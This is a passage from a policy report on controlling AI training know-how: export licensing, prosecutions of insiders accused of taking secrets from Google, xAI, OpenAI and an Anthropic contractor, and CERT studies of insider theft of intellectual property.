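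The legal category of Restricted Data could already cover some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model's instructions for a nuclear weapon may count as Restricted Data even if the model pieced them together from public sources. If an open-weight model contained such information and users could extract it, the weights themselves might be born secret. For a closed model, whose owner can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. The Institute for Law & AI describes a more ambitious approach, in which the Department of Energy would require permits for models likely to produce Restricted Data. It considers this somewhat unlikely, partly because the government might struggle to prove in advance that a developer had reason to expect harm to the United States.

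None of this covers training know-how. A method for mixing training data, or for keeping a training run going when chips fail, is not data about atomic weapons, even if someone later uses it to train a model that can provide information about them. To cover it, Congress would have to create a new category of secret information. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication of sensitive patent applications, but it offers little help because a developer that relies on trade secrecy has no reason to file one.

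### What existing law might allow

In a review completed while President Biden's 2023 order on AI was still in force, the Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing powers could not support a full licensing system for advanced chips and for the creation and spread of frontier models. Mark and Scher agree that Congress would have to act. They cite the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court requires clear authority from Congress before an agency takes on a matter of great economic or political importance.

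A rule limited to exports of know-how would be easier to defend legally, because Congress has expressly given Commerce power over exports of technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the export regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Commerce's control list no longer has an entry for model weights, so the department would probably have to list models or their weights again before it could control the knowledge needed to make them.

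Commerce already requires Americans to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. The rule defines support to include any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist that work, which is close to the broad definition of "assistance" in Part 810. If Commerce extended the rule to the training of frontier models, it would cover Americans who flew to Shanghai to advise a Chinese developer, even if they carried no documents. It is less certain that existing law would support the extension.

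### What a know-how licence would add

A know-how licence would cover three cases that a control on weights does not: a consultant who explains how to stabilise a training run, a joint venture whose American partner trains the other side's engineers, and a company that moves a research team to an office abroad. It would also let prosecutors bring charges over unauthorised help without proving that anyone disclosed a trade secret, as in the Ho case.

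Opponents can reply that AI companies have little wish to teach their competitors, and that other laws already address part of the problem. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, can review even minority foreign stakes in American companies that develop critical technology. Congress widened the committee's powers in 2018, partly because a Pentagon report had warned that Chinese investors were using such stakes to get access to start-ups working on AI and other technologies.

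But investment review does not cover a consulting contract, and a company's interests can change. A developer that is running out of money might sell its methods, or a foreign government might ask for a joint research laboratory in return for cheap electricity and a large data centre. A licence requirement would let the US government refuse such a deal even if the company wanted it. Nobody has published a count of these deals, so their frequency is hard to estimate.

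### Scope and speed

The vagueness of "training know-how" is a practical problem as well as a constitutional one, because an engineer needs to know before a meeting which facts she may mention. Supporters could answer that reactor companies have operated for decades under a definition that includes anything else the Secretary decides to call assistance. But those companies can check whether a drawing shows a part that touches the primary coolant, while an AI company has no comparable physical boundary.

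Drafters could narrow the rule to complete training codebases, detailed recipes for models above a certain size, and sustained technical advice to foreign developers. This would give companies clearer notice of what the rule covers, but it would leave single insights uncontrolled.

The rule would also need frequent revision. Mark and Scher estimate that a significant regulation can spend up to 90 days in a first White House review, 30 to 60 days out for public comment, and another 90 days in a final review. Rules that involve military or foreign affairs can skip the comment period, and BIS has moved faster on chips. After the October 2022 chip controls, Nvidia redesigned two products to comply, and BIS restricted the new versions a year later, waiving the usual 30-day wait. Officials could see those chips on the market, but they would learn about an unpublished training method only if a developer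 told them.

### Small secrets

Research on AI treaties has closely examined whether a government could detect forbidden work on algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) assumes an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence and lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying its limits on research. Such an agreement would go much further than an export licence, but the two would face some of the same difficulties.

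Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. He cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is more hardware than most people own, but Scher knows of no method for reliably finding every cluster of that size. A foreign group that received a hint about such a secret could therefore test it without attracting attention.

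Exploiting the hint at the frontier is harder, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most valuable innovations help much more at large scale. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors review the training code on large, known clusters and look for undisclosed methods. A secret group might discover something on a few chips but would be caught when it rented thousands. Inspectors would need access to data centres in other countries, which an American export rule would not give them.

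Small secrets can still be worth protecting. In 1940 American physicists chose not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which made graphite a good material for slowing the neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Mark and Scher quote a history of nuclear secrecy that suggests the German programme might have gone quite differently with the American figure. The American physicists kept the figure secret voluntarily, so the episode supports secrecy more than it supports licensing.

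### Staff and open research

Foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields, according to Just Security. If a know-how licence included a deemed-export rule like Part 810's, a developer might need permission before many of its researchers could read the training code. Just Security points to technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defence contractors already use to manage access by foreign staff. A plan for an AI company would include logs of how staff use internal models, personnel screening, restrictions on digital and physical access, staff training and regular audits.

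Such plans would make licensing more workable, and their logging and screening would also help against theft by Americans. But the plans would be harder to run at a company where researchers share results every day than at a laboratory with separate projects. Commerce could avoid most of the burden by exempting foreign employees, as it did in 2025, but the rule would then do little about the people who know the most.

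Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude from the failure of the encryption controls that the movement of skilled people can make restrictions on software ineffective over time. They cite Stanford University's AI Index for an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. Long waits for a licence to do their jobs would give foreign researchers another reason to work elsewhere, and they would take their general skills with them. A licence could forbid departing engineers to pass on specific unpublished methods, but a court might have trouble separating those methods from ordinary experience, and American prosecutors could do little about an engineer who had settled in Beijing.

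Academic researchers fear that they would again have to ask the government before teaching or publishing, as Bernstein did. The usual remedy is to exempt published work and fundamental research, as Part 810 and the export regulations both do. This would be of limited help to a university group that works with a company under a confidentiality agreement, or that wants to discuss an unfinished result with a colleague in Toronto. A broad exemption would also let a company release its methods to everyone, including the foreign developers the licence was meant to keep them from.

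## Court cases and incidents: insiders accused of taking AI secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, became a permanent resident of the United States in 2021, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Even if the government had then required licences to share training know-how, with the usual exemption for permanent residents, Google could have shown him its training infrastructure without one. From May 2022, he copied confidential files about that infrastructure to a personal account while he looked for work, and later for investors, in China. A jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and economic espionage in January 2026, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August.

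His trial produced the most detailed public record of an insider taking secrets from an AI developer. The evidence about insiders at xAI, OpenAI and one of Anthropic's contractors consists mostly of accusations that have not been proved at trial.

### What Ding took from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the chips, the software that manages them and the AI models that run on them.

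Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the note-taking program on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own Google Cloud account. He did this from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

The indictment sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Several concern Google's Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips it designs for itself, and the machines built from them. Others concern its systems of purchased graphics chips, the software that coordinates thousands of chips on one job, and a custom network card that moves data between machines at high speed. All of this is know-how about training infrastructure, and none of the categories covers model weights or the data mixtures and settings Google used to train its Gemini models.

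News reports give very different figures for the size of the theft, mainly because prosecutors kept finding more files and because the reports count different things. The US Department of Justice's original indictment, from March 2024, alleged the theft of more than 500 files, and the 2025 version raised this to more than 1,000. By the trial, the total had reached 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors charged only 105 of those documents as trade secrets. These run to 2,425 pages, according to The Wire China, which published the fullest account of the trial, and this is why the Justice Department's announcement of the verdict refers to "more than two thousand pages". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* still used the oldest figure when Ding was sentenced.

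By the best figures, Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, and prosecutors charged 105 of them as trade secrets. He uploaded another 66 files in December 2023, but the theft counts do not cover them.

### His other jobs

Ding had started talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. Over the next year and a half the recruiter put him in touch with six companies, without success. One of them thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. In spring 2022 the recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. Ding and the chairman spoke in May, the month of the first uploads. In June the company offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month.

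The Wire China quotes messages from that August in which the chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. Asked about confidentiality, he said it applied to the documents, but not to a person's knowledge once they had left the job. Trade secret law makes roughly the same distinction between a company's secrets and an engineer's general skill, but Ding still worked at Google and was copying the documents.

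He spent almost five months in China from late October 2022 and met investors on Rongshu's behalf while Google was still paying him. Three well-known investment firms turned the project down in spring 2023, one because the pitch gave too little technical detail. He then left Rongshu and founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which proposed to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups, accepted him. Prosecutors said he had given it a false reference in the name of a Google vice-president he had never met, using an email account he had set up himself.

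Google's employment agreement barred outside work related to its business, and he did not tell the company about either role. On 24 November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. A Zhisuan document from the same month said that his team had experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and only needed to "replicate and upgrade it".

### How Google missed the copying

Google discovered Ding's first upload about 19 months after it happened. The company's security measures sound demanding in the indictment, which describes software that monitored and logged data transfers, extra restrictions on sensitive documents, automatic limits on network access from China, and an alert for any employee who appeared to be in two places at once.

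Google's witnesses explained at the trial why the monitoring had failed. The software that tracks uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. Ding's copying also removed the authors' names and folder locations that the software used to identify internal documents.

The location alert also failed. While he was in China in December 2023, he had an intern scan his badge at the office on three days, and Google did not notice that his laptop was on another continent. The intern testified that colleagues often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office. If many employees do this for harmless reasons, a mismatch between badge and laptop locations is weak evidence of theft.

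Google did catch one upload, the 66 additional files that Ding sent to a second personal account on 2 December 2023. Some contained information about Google employees, which made security staff suspect that he planned to recruit colleagues for a new job. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google already had records of the earlier uploads but did not search them until three weeks later.

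Ding resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his access, searched his activity history and found the uploads. It referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next morning. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's insider-threat work had been "horrific". The investigator's decision on 8 December is stronger evidence for that judgement than the software's failure, because by then Google knew that Ding had sent internal files to a private account and it had only one employee's history to check.

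### The two offences

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes, in sections 1831 and 1832 of the criminal code. Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of each, one for every category of secret.

| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
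| What the thief intends or knows | Intends someone else to profit, and knows or intends that the owner will suffer | Intends or knows that the theft will benefit the foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine per count for an individual | $250,000 | $5 million |

An "instrumentality" is an organisation that a foreign government controls, such as a state-owned company. For either offence, prosecutors must also prove that the information was a trade secret.

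Before the trial, Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused. Courthouse News reported that he held that section 1831 does not require any contact with a foreign government, despite the word "espionage" in its title. A person can therefore commit economic espionage alone, without a handler or any payment, if he means the theft to help a foreign state. A conviction would not by itself prove that a government was behind the theft.

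### The verdict

Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had kept notes about his own work, as he had done since his first day at Google, and had planned a start-up, as many engineers in Silicon Valley do. They also disputed that the documents were secret, arguing that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and that Google's confidentiality labels were inconsistent (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). But the indictment had described access as limited to employees whose duties related to the subject.

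Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anyone, or that he opened them after the uploads. His lawyer said in closing arguments that the government was asking the jury to speculate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence expert found it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Prosecutors answered that the documents would have let Ding skip large parts of the design process.

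The jury took about three hours to convict a former Google engineer on all 14 counts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Section 1832 punishes someone who takes a trade secret intending that someone other than its owner profit from it, even if he never uses it, so the jury could convict Ding of theft without proof that the documents would work. The convictions establish that he stole valuable secrets, but not how much those secrets would have helped a Chinese company. Ding failed to raise money from investors who wanted more technical detail, which suggests that the documents had not helped him much.

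### What the government failed to prove

In June 2026 Chhabria denied Ding an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts but put off deciding whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

His main reason was that the government had charged thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence about the Chinese state came from later in 2023. That autumn, Ding looked for customers and partners among state-controlled organisations. In December he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme, through which the government pays researchers to bring their expertise to China. He wrote that his product would help China reach the international level in computing power. Chhabria had said at an earlier hearing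 that it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October.

Prosecutors responded that Ding might already have had the plan in May 2022. They also argued that he continued the same crime in December 2023 by downloading the stolen files to his personal computer, at a time when he was clearly seeking state-controlled customers. The judge replied that they had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at the trial.

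Chhabria doubted the later evidence as well as the timing, so the reversal reflects more than how the government presented its case. In passages quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to any official. By late 2023, he wrote, the evidence merely suggested "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

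That distinction matters beyond this case because many buyers of large computing systems in China belong to the state. An engineer who steals a design and hopes to sell the finished product to a state-owned company expects the company to benefit as any customer would. The appeal court will have to decide whether this expectation is enough for section 1831, unless the problem of timing settles the appeal first.

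Judges rarely overrule a jury in this way. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, reports that Chhabria called it "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without sufficient evidence on one element.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison and the defence asked for home confinement, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). On 1 September, Chhabria imposed 12 months less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which NDTV Profit reports as $25,000 and *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports as $2,500.

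The sentence was short compared with the legal maximum but longer than the zero to six months that the sentencing guidelines recommended. The guidelines for theft depend heavily on the victim's financial loss, and nobody had shown that Ding sold or used the files, which probably explains much of the gap between the guidelines and the government's request. Chhabria said the range did not reflect how serious the conduct was. He called it a systematic and brazen effort to steal, although two weeks earlier he had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

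Other trade secret thieves have gone to prison for much longer. Chenguang Gong, an engineer near Los Angeles, transferred more than 3,600 files about sensors that detect missile launches and help fighter aircraft evade missiles. He pleaded guilty to one count under section 1832 and was sentenced to 46 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His files concerned military technology developed for the US government, while Ding's were about commercial data centres. An engineer at an AI company comparing the two cases might conclude that a thief caught before using the secrets risks about a year in prison and the end of a career in the United States.

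The State Department needed much less proof than the prosecutors did. On 19 October 2026 it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, under an early 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The department asserted that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in significant theft or benefited from it, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry objected and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

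MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The indictment alleges that in November 2023 Ding signed over 7 per cent of the company to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. Both could be true, since the affiliate might not have paid before Google discovered the uploads about five weeks after he signed.

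The government is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing against his theft convictions. An appeal court could restore the espionage counts or overturn the theft convictions.

A licence rule modelled on Part 810 would have applied more clearly to Ding's second job than to his copying. As a permanent resident, he would have needed permission to advise a Chinese company on building training clusters, even if he relied only on memory. Prosecutors could have charged him for advising without it, as they charged Allen Ho, but the case would still have depended on the tip from Beijing.

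### Espionage charges in other industries

The government has struggled to win convictions under section 1831 before, even against a company owned by a foreign state. In 2018 it indicted Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker, over memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* reports that a judge acquitted the company of conspiracy and economic espionage after a trial without a jury. Fujian Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, United Microelectronics, had already pleaded guilty to trade secret theft.

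In July 2026 prosecutors also dropped a 15-year-old case against the Pangang Group, a state-owned Chinese company, and three of its subsidiaries. The dismissal bars them from bringing the same charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026).

A federal jury convicted Ji Wang, an expert on fibre lasers, of two counts of economic espionage and an attempt, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fiber laser expert convicted by a federal jury of economic espionage*. The technology in that case had military applications. The same documents about AI infrastructure could help a university, a start-up or a ministry, and a thief may not have decided which one to help when he copies them. Prosecutors will therefore often find it easier to prove the theft than the intended beneficiary.

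### Xuechen Li and xAI

Most employees who leave one AI developer for another stay in the same country, and when a dispute over what they took reaches court, it is usually a civil case. Xuechen Li, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's xAI in 2024 and helped train its Grok models. In August 2025, xAI sued him in federal court in California.

The complaint alleges that in late July 2025, just after selling about $7 million of xAI shares, Li copied confidential documents from his work laptop to personal storage. He resigned a few days later and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI said it found the copying in August while reviewing security software logs, and that Li admitted it at a meeting with his lawyers present. If xAI's dates are right, it noticed within about three weeks. Google took 19 months to notice the copying in its own case, but xAI had the advantage of knowing that Li had resigned and where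 he was going.

In early September a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Courts grant such orders to prevent harm while a case is pending, and this one did not establish that he had stolen anything. The reported admission comes from xAI's filing. An admission that he took files would not settle whether they contained trade secrets or whether he used any of them.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to hire its staff for their secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that complaint, while allowing xAI to revise it, because it said a good deal about what departing employees had done and very little about wrongdoing by OpenAI. A company that loses secrets to a rival therefore has to prove more than that the rival hired the person who took them.

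No foreign government appears in the case. A deemed-export rule would not have helped either, since Li was moving between two American companies.

### The recorder at OpenAI

A recording device can capture know-how that nobody has written down. Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found one behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Investigators believe it had been there since about 28 September. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked for the company since July 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026).

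Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. Alfozan was an employee with access to the building, but the complaint says he had no authority to enter that room or attend meetings there. In Ding's case, by contrast, the documents came from systems the engineer was allowed to use.

According to the complaint, cameras showed Alfozan near the room many times before staff found the recorder. He had allegedly asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms and where the company's leaders met. A chatbot account associated with his spouse contained questions about building an audio recorder, including details that matched the device. The complaint also says that on 5 October investigators linked a bag in the building to him and found his wallet, identity card and a similar recorder inside, as Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national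 working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) reports.

This is strong evidence if the complaint describes it accurately, but a complaint gives only the prosecution's side and needs to show only probable cause. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026. Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Prosecutors can prove this without showing that the meetings contained trade secrets, that the recorder captured anything useful, or that he meant to help a foreign country. When he announced the arrest, the FBI's director called protecting American AI a counterintelligence priority, but that is a statement of policy, and the charge does not allege that Saudi Arabia or any other state was involved.

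OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said on 14 October that it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It did not address what people said in the room. The device's contents appear to be encrypted, so the public does not know what it recorded. OpenAI made the statement only two weeks after the discovery. Fireworks AI gave a similar assurance about its own breach that month and withdrew it in November.

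### Claude Mythos Preview and a contractor's permissions

In April 2026 Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at hacking. Later that month Bloomberg reported that a small group who met in an online forum had been using it without authorisation. The group got in partly by using the permissions of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

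Bloomberg reported that the group had access from 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, so the unauthorised use lasted about two weeks before it became public. The group said it wanted to try new models and had not used this one for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

The group took no files, including the model weights, and could do only what an approved customer could do. Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the account. The incident still defeated the purpose of the restricted release, because Anthropic was worried about what people could do by using the model. Anthropic could choose which organisations received Mythos Preview, but it depended on each of them to control its own workers.

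The list of organisations that Commerce approved for Mythos 5 in June had the same weakness.

### How the cases compare

| | What left, or may have left | Apparent motive | Timing | How it came to light | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Documents on chips and training infrastructure | A senior job, then his own start-up | Uploads began 19 months before he resigned | Tip from outside | Convicted of theft; acquitted of espionage; both sides are appealing |
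| Li, xAI | Confidential documents, according to xAI | A job at a rival | Days before he resigned | xAI's review of its logs | Civil claim; temporary order in 2025 |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Possibly conversations in an executive meeting room | Unknown | While employed | Staff found the device | Charged |
| Contractor's worker, Anthropic | Use of a restricted model | Curiosity, according to the group | While the contractor had access | Press report | Anthropic opened an investigation |

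None of the four cases involves stolen weights. This may be because far fewer employees can access the weights file than can read internal documents or sit near a meeting room. It could also be because stealing weights takes more skill and skilled thieves are harder to catch, so fewer of these thefts become public. Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Money and career explain Ding's conduct better than loyalty to a government. He approached several private companies before any state-controlled one. He told the FBI that he took the notes only for his career, but the judge excluded that interview from the trial because agents had not read him his rights. Li's alleged motive was similar, although his new employer was American.

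Companies commonly review what employees copied in the weeks before they resigned. xAI says such a review caught Li. A 30-day review would have found Ding's 66 December files but missed the 1,255 documents, because he stopped uploading those almost eight months before he resigned. Google's logs went back far enough that a longer review could have found them.

Automated monitoring did not uncover the main theft in Ding's case and apparently played no part in finding the recorder. It did flag Ding's last uploads, but a person then accepted his explanation. On this limited evidence, a company might gain more by investigating each alert thoroughly than by collecting more data about its staff.

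### Which thefts become public

Google learned about Ding's start-up because he advertised it. He spoke at a public event, used Google's name in his pitch and claimed to be one of ten people in the world who could build such a system. If he had taken an ordinary job in Shanghai and kept the files to himself, Google would probably have closed the case after he signed the statement of 8 December. It would have recorded one employee's carelessness and the deletion of 66 files. Other companies may have closed similar cases without knowing what they had missed.

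An employer that discovers a theft may prefer to quietly dismiss the person and ask for the files back, because a lawsuit puts its security failures on the record and a trial can force it to explain its secrets to a jury. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Without a court case, outsiders have only the company's description and can't judge whether the conduct resembled theft.

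Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. Rights groups criticised its prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed. The department kept looking for Chinese economic espionage after the programme ended, and it publicised Ding's case heavily. Investigators find more offences in a group when they look harder at it, so defendants' nationalities are poor evidence of who steals secrets and would be an even worse basis for deciding which employees to watch.

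These cases also can't give a rate of theft, which would require knowing how many people had similar access and how many of them took something without being noticed. Public cases from American companies don't show what Chinese developers lose to their own staff or to Americans. Research on hundreds of insider cases in other industries can show which patterns recur, though it is also based on people who were caught.

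## What large samples of insider theft show

Since 2001, researchers at CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, have collected cases of employees, contractors and business partners who harmed organisations that trusted them. They treat theft of intellectual property as a separate category from fraud and sabotage. This category covers confidential information such as source code, product designs and business plans, so it would also include model weights and training know-how. The cases come from many kinds of companies and public bodies, and most predate frontier AI developers.

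### Two patterns of theft

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) examines 48 thefts committed and prosecuted in the United States. The researchers used court records and press reports, and sorted the cases into two patterns after long group discussions.

Ninety-two per cent of the thieves were men. In 27 of the cases, the thief was classed as an "entitled independent", an employee who helps to build something at work and comes to think of it as his own. Then the company refuses him a raise, a promotion or a transfer, or a competitor offers him a job. He copies the material shortly before he leaves, with little planning and usually without hiding it. More than a third of the entitled independents had no particular use in mind and took the information in case they ever needed it.

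The other 21 cases involved an "ambitious leader", who recruits or guides insiders for some larger purpose, such as starting a competing business. At one securities firm, the head of public finance had his employees collect documents for a competitor. Over a weekend he sent in resignation letters for himself and all his recruits, and the group started work at the competitor the following week.

| | Entitled independents | Ambitious leaders | All 48 cases |
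|---|---|---|---|
| Showed signs of dissatisfaction | 33% | 10% | 23% |
| Stole within their own area of work | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| Had helped develop what they stole | 37% | 62% | 48% |
| Planned more than a month before leaving | 33% | 71% | 50% |
| Began stealing more than a month before leaving | 19% | 43% | 29% |
| Stole within a month of resigning | 52% | 62% | 56% |
| Actively deceived the employer | 22% | 43% | 31% |

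The evidence for a sense of entitlement is thin. Moore and colleagues point out that 60 per cent of the entitled independents had either helped develop the information or signed an agreement about who owned it. But a signed agreement is at least as good a sign that the person knew the information belonged to the company. The researchers also suggest that entitled independents are more likely than ambitious leaders to steal work they had produced themselves, although the researchers' figures show the opposite.

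"Ambitious leader" is also a loose label. Only about nine of the 48 cases involved more than one insider. The group includes all 12 thefts intended to benefit a foreign company or government, because the researchers counted wanting to help another country as a form of recruitment. An engineer who acted alone could therefore count as an ambitious leader.

In just over half of the ambitious-leader cases, the main insider had access to only part of what they wanted. Most of them recruited colleagues to get the rest, but one instead asked her supervisor to put her on a sensitive project a few weeks before she left the country with a company laptop. Moore and colleagues infer that dividing up access forces a thief to plan more and involve more people, which gives the employer more chances to notice.

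### Who steals, and when

*An Analysis of Technical Observations in Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Cases* (Hanley, Dean and colleagues, 2011) covers 50 thefts from the same database. Engineers and scientists committed 44 per cent of them, managers 18 per cent, salespeople 14 per cent and programmers 10 per cent. In the sample of 48, almost three-quarters of the thieves already had permission to open what they took. None used system or database administrator privileges.

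CERT compared thieves with other offenders in its database, not with honest colleagues, so these figures don't show that engineers are unusually likely to steal. If engineers made up 44 per cent of the staff at these companies, they would be no more likely to steal than other staff. The figures for dissatisfaction have the same weakness, since many honest employees are also unhappy at work.

The best-known finding is that 56 per cent of the 48 thieves stole something within a month of leaving, compared with 9 per cent of offenders across all the crimes in CERT's database. Nearly two-thirds of the thieves had already accepted another job or started a competing company. WESA, a Pittsburgh radio station, reports that Randall Trzeciak, one of the CERT researchers, said 70 per cent of internal data theft happens within 30 days of an employee announcing a departure.

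Even by the higher figure, a 30-day review would miss almost a third of thefts. It may also find only part of what a thief took, because CERT counted anyone who stole something in that month, even if they had started earlier. Xuechen Li's alleged copying at xAI fits the common pattern, but Linwei Ding's main uploads at Google do not.

CERT's later collections are much larger, but they mix theft with fraud and sabotage. The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) drew on more than 3,000 incidents. Dismissal was the most common recorded source of stress (375 incidents), followed by resignation (245) and an internal change of position (55). Leaving a job therefore looks like a risky time for several kinds of insider crime.

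Unhappiness is a poor warning sign for theft, and a company that watched only its disgruntled employees would miss most thieves. *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement*, a 2019 slide deck from the Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT, covers about 1,100 insiders. Only 51 showed signs of disgruntlement, and two-thirds of those had committed sabotage. A later academic study, *The prince of insiders*, found that people who steal intellectual property may come across as charming star employees.

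Business partners and their workers made up 20 per cent of the insiders covered in a second set of slides, the Software Engineering Institute's *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019). In one case, a document-imaging firm received a technology company's trade secrets to copy before a lawsuit. An overworked employee at the firm informally hired a relative to help, and the relative posted the secrets online, causing a loss of about $25 million.

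### How the information left and who noticed

Hanley and colleagues found that 30 per cent of the thieves sent information out by work email, 30 per cent used removable media such as CDs and thumb drives, and 28 per cent downloaded it over a remote connection. Some used more than one method. Thieves used laptops and removable media more often for source code and software than for business plans, perhaps because the files were larger. The researchers had picked cases likely to have left technical traces, so their sample understates the theft of paper documents.

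Gardner and colleagues also counted 80 incidents involving paper and 42 in which people passed on information by talking, compared with 141 involving email. The real number of spoken leaks is probably much higher, because a conversation leaves no file for an investigator to find.

In the sample of 48 thefts, non-technical employees discovered 72 per cent of those for which Moore and colleagues could identify the discoverer. Customers, informants and the sudden appearance of a competitor also exposed thefts. One man stole his employer's source code and demonstrated a slightly modified version of the product at a trade show, where his former colleagues saw it and told the authorities.

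Ding's presentation in Beijing exposed him in a similar way. But AI developers may get fewer such tips, because a competitor can use a stolen training method without showing it to anyone, and customers would see only that the competitor's model had improved.

### Breach reports and cost surveys

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly count by the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 data breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. A breach is an incident in which an unauthorised person is confirmed to have obtained data. Almost a hundred organisations supplied the data, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers.

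Insiders deliberately misused their access in 766 of these breaches, or about 3.4 per cent. Employees' mistakes caused more than twice as many. Deliberate misuse accounted for 8 per cent of breaches in the 2024 report and 7 per cent in the 2025 report. Verizon attributes some of the decline to differences in who contributed data. The share would also fall if outside attacks grew while insider misuse stayed the same, so the decline is weak evidence that employees have become more honest.

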